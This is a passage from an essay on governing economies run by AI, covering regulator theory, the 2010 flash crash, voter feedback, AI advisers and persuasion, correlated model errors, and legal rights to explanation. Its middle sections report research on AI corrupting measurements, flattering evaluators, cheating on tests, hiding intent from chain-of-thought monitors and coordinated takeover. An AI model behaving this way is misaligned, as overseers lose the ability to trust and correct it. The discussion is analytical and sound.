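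Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that a device that copies its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, agrees that the definition of a model is far too permissive for the theorem to show that capable agents need one. The theorem also measures success by how predictable the outcome is, which suits politics poorly because lending that is always zero is perfectly predictable.

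Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a more widely applicable result by changing what it means to have a model. They show that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. But these beliefs depend partly on how the observer views the regulator, and the model may be trivial. This is how they explain simple artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

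None of this shows that a parliament has to understand the credit market to steer it. Conant and Ashby's distinction between reacting to errors and reacting to their causes is more useful here. A cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature by increasing heat production, but if nerves in the skin detect cold air, the brain can respond before the blood cools. A regulator that reacts only to errors can never eliminate them completely. This is acceptable when the error is a slight drop in blood temperature, but not when the harm is irreversible.

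Wentworth also works out when an ideal regulator would need a model. This happens when it has to gather information before finding out which of many different problems it will face, and must store no more than necessary. It then does best to store whatever it has learned about the state of the system, since any part of this may turn out to matter. A legislature is in a somewhat similar position. It doesn't know whether next year will bring a credit shortage, a run on the banks or a large fraud, so it has a reason to keep people who know how banking works in general. This is only an analogy, since the proof covers regulators that make the best possible decisions, but it helps explain why a legislature may need a model when a thermostat doesn't.

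### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American regulators had to act before they had a full explanation. That afternoon, share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated and released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

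The SEC approved its first circuit breaker rules about sixteen weeks before the final report on the flash crash came out. In a press release of 10 June, the SEC (2010) announced single-stock circuit breakers, which would require exchanges to pause trading in certain shares if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. At the time, City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* still described the crash as unexplained. On 10 September, the SEC (2010) extended the circuit breakers from the S&P 500 to the larger Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds, and clarified how exchanges should cancel erroneous trades.

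The official report on the 2010 flash crash described a nervous market and one very large seller. At 2:32 p.m., according to the passage quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the seller started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, so it would sell faster whenever trading became heavier. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and described how traders had spread the shock from futures to other markets. Even after the report appeared, the operator of the futures exchange disputed how much the sale mattered, because it made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract.

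Understanding outcomes was enough for the circuit breakers because the conditions were unusually favourable. Everyone could see the fall, prices could be clearly compared with those five minutes earlier, and a five-minute pause in one share does little damage. Exchanges could also cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. During the crash, the futures exchange's software had paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed, without anyone having to diagnose the problem during the pause.

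But the regulators knew how exchanges matched buyers with sellers, and they had decades of experience with trading halts. By the time of the preliminary report, they were focusing on trading between 2 and 3 p.m. and on the largest holders of the futures, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. They could also question the people who had placed the orders.

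A pause can also limit a crash without preventing the next one. To decide whether to restrict selling programs of this kind, regulators would need to know what part the program had played in the crash, which the exchange disputed. A circuit breaker triggered by a 10% move in five minutes would never respond to lending that falls by a third over two years.

### Judging governments by results

Popper's account depends on voters being able to judge a government by its results, at least roughly. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters often punish governments for things beyond their control. In their best-known example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimated that the attacks lowered Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points in that November's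 presidential election, although he could hardly have prevented them.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged this finding in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). Using data on fatal shark attacks across the United States and presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, they found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. When they applied the original method to elections in states where no shark attacks had occurred, it quite often produced apparent effects of a similar size. Achen and Bartels defended their result, but one election in one state is too little evidence for a general claim about voters.

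Their wider case doesn't depend on the shark attacks, because they also argued that voters punish governments for droughts and floods, and that income growth shortly before an election affects the result much more than growth over the whole term. If they are right about timing, a government can gain votes by arranging strong income growth in its final year, and voters will be especially bad at punishing harm that takes a long time to appear.

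In a simple model, voting by results improves government even when voters know nothing about policy. Suppose half of all governments are competent. A competent government gets good results 70% of the time, and an incompetent one 40%. Voters keep a government that gets good results and replace any other with one picked at random. After one election, the share of competent governments rises from 50% to 57.5%. If luck matters more, so that the chances of good results are 55% and 50%, the share rises only to 51.25%.

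Voters can improve their government without understanding it, but they improve it less when results depend less on who governs. This could become a serious problem if AI systems ran the economy in much the same way whichever party was in office. Voters could still remove a tyrant, which mattered most to Popper, as long as the people and systems that carry out the state's orders accepted the election result.

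### When nobody understands the parts

These arguments show that people can manage without understanding the whole. Someone who thinks formal power will be empty can accept this and object that today, nearly every part has a person who understands it. In Hayek's example, a few people know directly about the new demand for tin. Lindblom's watchdogs know how a policy affects the interest they protect. Hayek explains that such limited knowledge is enough because people's fields of vision overlap sufficiently for information to spread.

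A loan officer knows her local customers and can tell when a rule makes her turn down good borrowers. She can complain to her manager, talk to a journalist or refuse to apply the rule. If AI systems take over her job and the jobs around it, they may have more information about each borrower than she did. But there may be nobody left who can tell when loans are being refused for a bad reason, and no employee whose refusal to apply a rule would make the bank reconsider. People would then understand neither the parts nor the whole, which hasn't happened in any modern economy.

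This is the best answer to the claim that nothing would change, but it makes the present sound more orderly than it is. Companies rely on old software that none of their current staff fully understand. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks held mortgage securities whose risks their managers had badly misjudged. Hayek's point is also that decisions should use local knowledge, which doesn't strictly require a human to hold it, and an AI system might use it well. But replacing the person would remove someone who could object on other people's behalf. How much of that ability societies lose depends on which jobs they hand over and whether anyone still checks the work.

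Feedback has its own weaknesses, which better local knowledge could partly offset. When harm is slow, people may act on old information for years, as they did with asbestos, which can cause disease decades after someone breathes it in. Hidden harm may never show up in the figures, such as the loss of firms that nobody was able to start. When harm is irreversible, learning from the first error comes too late. Feedback based on a proxy is only as reliable as the proxy. For example, a candle under a thermostat will keep the reading high while the room goes cold.

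Understanding how a harm comes about can help people act before it occurs. In 1974, chemists published a theory of how CFCs could destroy ozone, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. If governments had known only the state of the ozone layer, they would have had much less reason to act before the hole appeared.

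People have dealt with slow and hidden harms before, often late and after great losses, so these weaknesses don't show that an AI-run society would be impossible to steer. But they make the historical record less reassuring, because it is mostly evidence about problems that people noticed and could still repair.

### How much understanding is enough

Zhu and colleagues' point that adequate understanding depends on its purpose suggests that people should understand enough for the particular decision they face. Their understanding is adequate if they can choose among the available options better than they would by accepting or refusing everything, and if they would discover a mistake in time to do something about it.

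By this standard, outcome-level understanding is enough when harm appears quickly, people can observe it in a way the system can't distort, and they have a response that they know pushes in the right direction and can undo if it fails. People need mechanism-level understanding when one of these conditions is missing and they have no other safeguard. They also need it to design a replacement for a system.

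| Decision | What people need to know |
|---|---|
| Pausing trading in a share after a sudden fall | The recent price, and that a short pause does little harm |
| Voting out a government after years of hardship | How things have gone, and who was responsible |
| Adjusting a capital rule when lending falls | How lending responds, plus enough about the cause to rule out a harmful fix |
| Replacing the system that allocates credit | What the old system did, why it failed and how the new one would behave |
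| Preventing a harm that nobody can undo | What would cause it, before it happens |
| Deciding whether to go on trusting a measure of success | What links the measure to the thing people care about, and who could manipulate it |

Different people can hold different parts of this understanding, as they can with the steps of changing course. The number of people a society needs who understand mechanisms depends on how often it faces decisions like those in the lower half of the table.

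A society can also use the two kinds of understanding in sequence. If lending to new firms fell, parliament could offer them public loans for a year, with a cap on the total. It would need to know little more than that credit had become scarce and that the country could afford the losses if most of the loans went bad. But somebody would have to find out why lending had fallen by the end of the year, or parliament would be no better able to decide what to do next.

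## The case for letting AI do the understanding

If parliament has a year to find out why lending to new firms fell, an AI system may be the obvious investigator. It could read every loan application in the country and compare all the lenders' models far faster than a committee of economists could. More generally, if AI makes the world too complex for people to follow, people might use AI to cope with it.

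Some who argue for letting AI do the understanding mean that AI systems will understand the credit market and keep it working, and that people don't need to understand it if the systems are trustworthy. Others mean that AI systems will explain the market to people, who can then decide for themselves.

### Trusting what nobody understands

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a future in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software, make most trades and handle complicated lawsuits. The people still working in these fields would rely on AI to tell them what was going on. Christiano didn't think this was bad in itself. He already can't explain what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse, and trusts that somebody has made it serve goals he likes. In the future he described, no human could explain the warehouse, but that might not matter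 if the AI systems running it served the same goals.

Other AI systems would do most of the work of catching mistakes and misconduct. Christiano expects this even if things go well, because good AI would keep bad AI in check. In the credit case, the central bank's supervisory model might detect that lenders were turning away sound young firms and stop them, without any member of parliament learning how.

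For this to work, people have to be able to trust all of these systems, including those that monitor the others, and the systems must not all fail together. One lender's faulty model does limited harm if the supervisory model catches the fault. But if both models learned from the same data that young firms are bad risks, the supervisory model won't catch the fault. Christiano was mainly worried that AI systems everywhere, including the monitors, might try to take power from people at the same time, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes.

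Christiano also explained why trust may be hard to establish. The less people understand about a field, the more they have to train AI systems on measured results, and a system may then learn to corrupt the measurements. It might flatter the people who judge it, write code that fools simple tests, or take over a server so that anyone who investigates later finds nothing wrong. If people catch and penalise this, the system may learn to behave well or to misbehave only where nobody will notice. He said it was unclear which would happen, and the system would have a clean record in either case.

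In his optimistic scenario, people don't depend on AI this heavily until they have solved such problems or found that they aren't real. He thinks experiments would probably give clear evidence in advance. But somebody has to run those experiments, interpret them and decide that the systems are ready, so this route requires a good deal of human understanding from the start. Because the lenders' models revise their own rules many times a day, somebody also has to keep checking that α, the agreement of interests in Aghion and Tirole's model, stays high.

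### AI as an aid to scrutiny

People can use AI to explain things without trusting it to make decisions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues for using it this way in American government. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to oversee the experts. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted this difficulty during a technical Supreme Court case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The law makes agencies keep records, give reasons and answer comments, but these procedures have also become hard to follow. A recent change to one number in the air quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

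Caputo would have agencies publish a plain explanation of each proposed rule, with links to the evidence. A chatbot would tell people how the rule would affect them and help them write comments that the agency had to take seriously, and the agency would use AI to group the comments by the objections they raised. A person who lost a claim for disability benefits would learn which evidence was insufficient and what would help on appeal, instead of the form letter she might get today. Congressional staff could ask which assumptions an agency used in its cost estimate, and how the result would change if the agency put a different value on a life or on harm in the distant future.

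This last use is close to what parliament needs in the credit case. A member could ask how far the capital rule would have to change before small loans became profitable again, and which assumption mattered most to the answer. She would gain some mechanism-level understanding without spending years studying banks. If the answers were reliable, AI would lower g(E), the boss's cost of informing herself.

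Caputo is most hopeful about AI for high-volume, routine decisions, such as those on benefit claims, in which officials apply fixed criteria. Technical rules are harder, because AI can't remove scientific uncertainty. When a decision turns on values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, he wants AI to make the choice clear and leave it to people.

Caputo acknowledges many risks. An agency could design its chatbot to play down the downsides of its own proposals. Interest groups could flood agencies with synthetic comments, wealthy groups could buy better AI than ordinary citizens have, and suppliers could gain power over agencies that depend on their systems. Officials could approve whatever the system recommends without checking it, or present a political choice as a technical result. Among other safeguards, he would require agencies to present the best arguments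 for the alternatives, and would audit officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

Caputo's plan also depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what people oversee. He expects this because checking work is generally cheaper than producing it, and because auditors can reuse an audit once they have designed it. He accepts that if the cost of audits keeps pace with complexity, his reforms will just add another layer of procedure.

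### Whether the explanations are true

An AI system can give a clear and convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe asking a model to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones and carried the 1, the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the activity inside the network, they instead found one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit.

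Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this "chain of thought" might be better evidence of how they reason. Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But the researchers could catch the omissions only because they had planted the hints, and an official reading an AI system's reasons for refusing a loan wouldn't know what to look for.

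A chain of thought can still be very useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that an AI monitor caught a model cheating on programming tasks much more often when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing that intention down. Written reasoning seems most informative when nobody rewards a system for making it look good. This is a problem for explanations meant for the public, because an agency will be tempted to favour whichever system's letters lead to the fewest appeals.

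Caputo replies that human explanations are unreliable too. Psychologists have found that people often can't tell what influenced their own judgments, and a benefits official may not know why she turned down a claim. AI has an advantage because people can run it again, and Caputo suggests testing a system's stated reasons against its decisions in similar cases. Suppose a lender's model turns down a bakery, citing its short trading history. An examiner could submit the same application with three more years of trading. If the model still rejects it, the stated reason was false or incomplete. The examiner couldn't run this test on a loan officer, who would remember the first application.

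The test works for decisions that a system makes thousands of times. It helps much less with an AI system's explanation of why lending fell across the country, because nobody can rerun the last two years with a different capital rule.

### Informing and steering

Even an adviser that says only true things has influence, because it chooses which of them to mention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much influence AI can have when it tries to persuade, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

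| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers.

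In the policy conversations, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, which earlier research had found to be the most effective strategy. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader made many false claims.

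So parliament can't keep an adviser neutral just by asking it to stick to information. An AI system could turn members against the capital rule with thirty true facts about bakeries that couldn't get loans, while leaving out three about banks that failed. Making it give short answers slowly might weaken its influence, but people in the experiment also felt they learned less when the AI wrote this way.

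The results don't show that every AI adviser will steer people. These systems were told to persuade, and one told to give a balanced summary might behave differently. The participants were paid volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among those contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a legislator might consult her adviser every day, which would give the effect little time to fade.

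Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people could end up better informed if developers made accuracy a priority, since some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. They warn that developers could also decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give developers political influence even if every party and campaign had access to the same AI.

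### Ten thousand voters and one adviser

An adviser that millions of people use can also undo one of the advantages of voting. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 10,001 voters have to choose between two credit policies, one of which is better, and each voter has a 51% chance of choosing it. On average, 10,001 × 0.51 ≈ 5,101 of them will be right. If they make their mistakes independently, the number who are right typically varies by about

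√(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 50

A majority needs 5,001 votes, which is two of these typical variations below the average, so the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

If all of the voters follow one adviser that is right 51% of the time, the majority is also right 51% of the time. It takes surprisingly few followers to do most of this damage:

| Voters who follow the adviser | How often the majority is right |
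|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| All 10,001 | 51% |

Independent voters choose the better policy by an average margin of only about 200 votes, so a thousand people who always vote together will almost always decide the result.

Someone who favours AI advice can answer that nobody would consult an adviser barely better than a coin toss. If everyone followed an adviser that was right 95% of the time, the majority would be right 95% of the time too. Real voters' mistakes aren't independent, since many of them follow the same news. If each voter had only a 49% chance of being right, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority would be right just 2% of the time, and a good adviser would help greatly. But when everyone relies on the same adviser, nobody outvotes it when it is wrong, and no disagreement alerts people to the mistake.

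### Using several advisers

People could keep some of this protection by consulting several AI systems. Suppose parliament has three advisers that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. In one case, their mistakes are independent. In the other, a shared blind spot makes all three wrong on 10% of questions, and their remaining mistakes are independent.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
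|---|---|---|
| Majority of three advisers is right | 90% | 87% |
| Majority of five such advisers is right | 94% | 89% |
| All three agree but are wrong, as a share of the times they agree | 1.5% | 14% |

With the shared blind spot, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many advisers parliament adds. The bottom row may matter more, because people tend to take agreement as a sign they can stop worrying. Here, people who rely on agreement are about nine times as likely to be wrong as they would be with independent advisers.

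AI systems from different companies seem to share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Parliament would therefore have to test both how often each of its AI advisers is right and whether they fail on the same questions.

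Another approach is to make advisers argue against each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. They could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This is more encouraging than the persuasion experiments, where nobody was there to point out what the AI had left out.

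But one debater in each pair had the right answer to defend, and the evidence for it was in the story. In a dispute about credit, both advisers might be wrong. If one blames the capital rule and the other says that new firms have become worse risks, neither has a reason to mention that all the lenders rely on the same sign of reliability. Parliament could ask each adviser to name something that would show its explanation to be wrong. The adviser that blames the capital rule might have to accept that it is wrong if lending doesn't recover in a region where parliament suspends the rule for six months. Members could judge the result for themselves, provided they had agreed beforehand what would count as a recovery.

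Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. A delegate for people who couldn't get loans could act as one of Lindblom's watchdogs, which they don't have today. It would be less useful if it ran on the same model as the lenders' systems and missed the same things.

### Checked proofs that few people understand

Mathematics gives an idea of what people gain when they can check an AI system's work without following it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that every step of the proofs had passed a check in Lean. Experts who spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, although OpenAI had said that nobody had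 made progress on these problems for at least a decade. The check established that the proofs were valid, but it could not show where their ideas came from. OpenAI also published an account of how the proofs came together, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the model wrote it afterwards, reconstructing the process from reasoning that OpenAI kept private.

The collection OpenAI released on 6 October was far larger. Its 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s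 AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Mathematicians disagree about how readable the manuscripts are. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one says a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said that a new era had begun for mathematics. These are a few people's reactions to a very large collection. IBTimes Australia's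 *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings.

People can use a checked proof without reading it if they only need to know whether the theorem is true, but to adapt its method to another problem they have to know why it works. They also need some understanding to decide which questions are worth asking. Some of the October problems were so specific, or ran so counter to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself.

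The number of machine-written texts is a further difficulty. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, objects that people have to start checking after a huge number have already appeared, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. So even in mathematics, where checking works best, people still have to spend time on understanding as well as checking.

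Governments have fewer opportunities for this kind of checking. Software could confirm that a forecast follows from its assumptions, but not that lenders will respond to a new rule as the forecast assumes. The closest parliament could come is to have AI advisers predict the effects of many small policy changes and record how accurate they were. An adviser that did well over several hundred predictions would have earned some trust, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. But parliament couldn't build such a record for changes as rare as replacing the whole credit system.

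### Better results and the right to rule

If an AI system did earn this trust, people would still have to decide whether to let it rule them. Danaher applied Estlund's argument about rule by those who know best to algorithms. Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites his term for the mistake of thinking it does, the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her patient that he should stop smoking, but this doesn't give her the right to take away his cigarettes.

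The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more favourable test. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record independently. Central banks come reasonably close to meeting this test. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them, and if one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. *Cognitive Comparability* argues that these checks would all weaken together if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the system does. The system could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

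How serious this is depends on why people can't follow the reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges couldn't see how the score was calculated because the company behind it claimed trade secrecy. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help if an AI system reasoned in ways that no human mind could follow. *Cognitive Comparability* predicts that a superintelligent ruler would reason this way, but acknowledges that its own conclusions would change substantially if better tools could make such reasoning clear to people.

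The Wisconsin court let judges consider the score but didn't let it determine the sentence. The score can remain advice as long as a judge can form her own view of the defendant. If she has no independent basis for disagreeing with the score, she is in Justice Stevens's position and will probably follow it. Using AI to explain things then amounts to trusting it with the decision, even though the judge still signs the sentence.

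*Cognitive Comparability* suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. By that standard, an AI system might be allowed to route food deliveries, because people notice when shelves are empty. The case for letting it decide which new firms get credit would be much weaker, since hardly anyone notices when a firm never opens because it was refused a loan.

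## Legal duties to explain decisions

When a bank uses a model to turn down a baker's loan application, she could try to work out why, perhaps with an AI system's help, but the bank is in a much better position to tell her. Many people think that anyone who uses AI to make decisions should have to explain them to the person affected, a court or a regulator, and some laws already require this. Such a duty would lower g(E), the cost of becoming informed, by making the better-informed side bear part of it.

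### Why anyone would owe an explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the duty on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to present their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adapt their own behaviour to the rules. The baker needs the bank's reasons to learn that it counts years of trading, so that she can wait before applying again, or to find that it recorded the wrong opening date for her shop, so that she can object. Vredenburgh thinks this matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people haven't chosen to join and can't easily leave.

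In her view, people have a right when protecting a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat requires limiting a decision-maker's freedom, and the burden of doing so is tolerable. She argues that opaque decisions are such a threat. The right covers causal explanations of how the rules produced a decision and normative explanations of what is supposed to justify the rules. A bank that explains a refusal by saying "You have traded for only a year" gives a causal explanation. To give a normative one, it would have to defend counting years of trading.

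The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public as a whole is owed explanations. MINT Research's *New Draft* summarizes his argument that people are using secret, complex and inscrutable computer systems to strengthen old forms of power and create new ones. Such power has to be legitimate, and Lazar thinks it is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is. On this view, even people whose loans were approved are owed an explanation of the credit system.

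People need to be able to tell a legitimate government from an illegitimate one if they are going to replace bad rulers. This ability therefore matters for course correction whichever theory of legitimacy is right, even if a government might be legitimate without ordinary people knowing it.

*No right to an explanation* rejects most forms of the right, including a right to reasons for a particular bureaucratic decision. Reasons may not be what people most need. A baker who wants a loan might benefit more from a cheap, quick appeal that corrected most errors than from a good explanation of an error that nobody corrects. Publishing the rules also helps unreliable people look reliable.

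She can plan around a rule only if it lasts, but a lender that keeps improving its model's predictions of repayment will keep changing its rules. If the law makes the lender keep its rules fixed for a year, its predictions will probably be less accurate. In the imaginary country, where the models revise their rules many times a day, an accurate explanation may be useless within hours.

### Reasons that an agency has to stand on

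American government agencies have had to explain their decisions for decades. Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility company bought some of its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The SEC, which regulates securities, refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company as other investors could. It based its refusal on rules it thought courts had already set for company managers. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts had set no such rules. It also held that it could uphold the SEC's order only on the grounds the SEC had given, and sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same decision for reasons drawn from its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

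So the managers got better reasons and still lost. But the rule that courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave makes it harder for lawyers to defend a careless decision by inventing a good reason later.

The reasons must also be adequate. In 1981, a federal agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Most manufacturers had planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found that the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags instead. It said that an agency must "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action".

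Under these rules, a central bank that let its supervisory model change a capital requirement would need a reason that it had relied on at the time. "The model recommended it" would probably not satisfy a court that asked about the alternatives. But officials could have the model write a long, plausible justification and sign it. Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that a model's stated reasoning may leave out what changed its answer.

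Courts occasionally find that the reason someone gave for a decision was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. Without the internal records, it would have had little to check the reason against. For an AI system, such records would include the versions of the model and the data it used, and someone would have to preserve them.

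### What lenders tell American applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires private lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, though they don't have to meet the standards of *State Farm*. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say she failed to reach the qualifying score. If it used a credit report, a separate law requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report and to disclose any credit score it relied on, along with the main factors behind that score.

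The official commentary on the act's regulation requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even if an applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. But lenders don't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and regulators can also enforce the rules.

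The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, said in a 2022 circular that a lender must give specific reasons for denying credit even if it uses an algorithm, such as an AI model, that is too complex for it to identify them. The bureau can withdraw the circular, which is only guidance, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so only Congress can abolish it. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changes to the act's regulation, but they didn't concern this duty. They were mainly about whether lenders are liable for discriminatory effects they didn't intend.

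People often ignore legal notices. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up to an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% failed to notice that the terms of service took their first-born child as payment. A letter refusing a loan is shorter, concerns the reader personally and arrives when she has a reason to care, so she is much more likely to read it. The duty to explain can also have an effect if she throws the letter away, because a lender that must be able to give specific reasons has to be more careful about using a model whose refusals it can't explain.

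### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In most cases they can also give their own view, contest the decision and have a person review it.

The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the duty to explain decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score, and a bank used it to refuse a man a loan. SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, while the bank could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank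 to refuse "in almost all cases". The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which can explain the score.

Less than two years later, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what a good explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

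The Austrian court's expert wanted her to receive the formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. With the list, she could have checked that the company really used that formula. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because people can't readily understand them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

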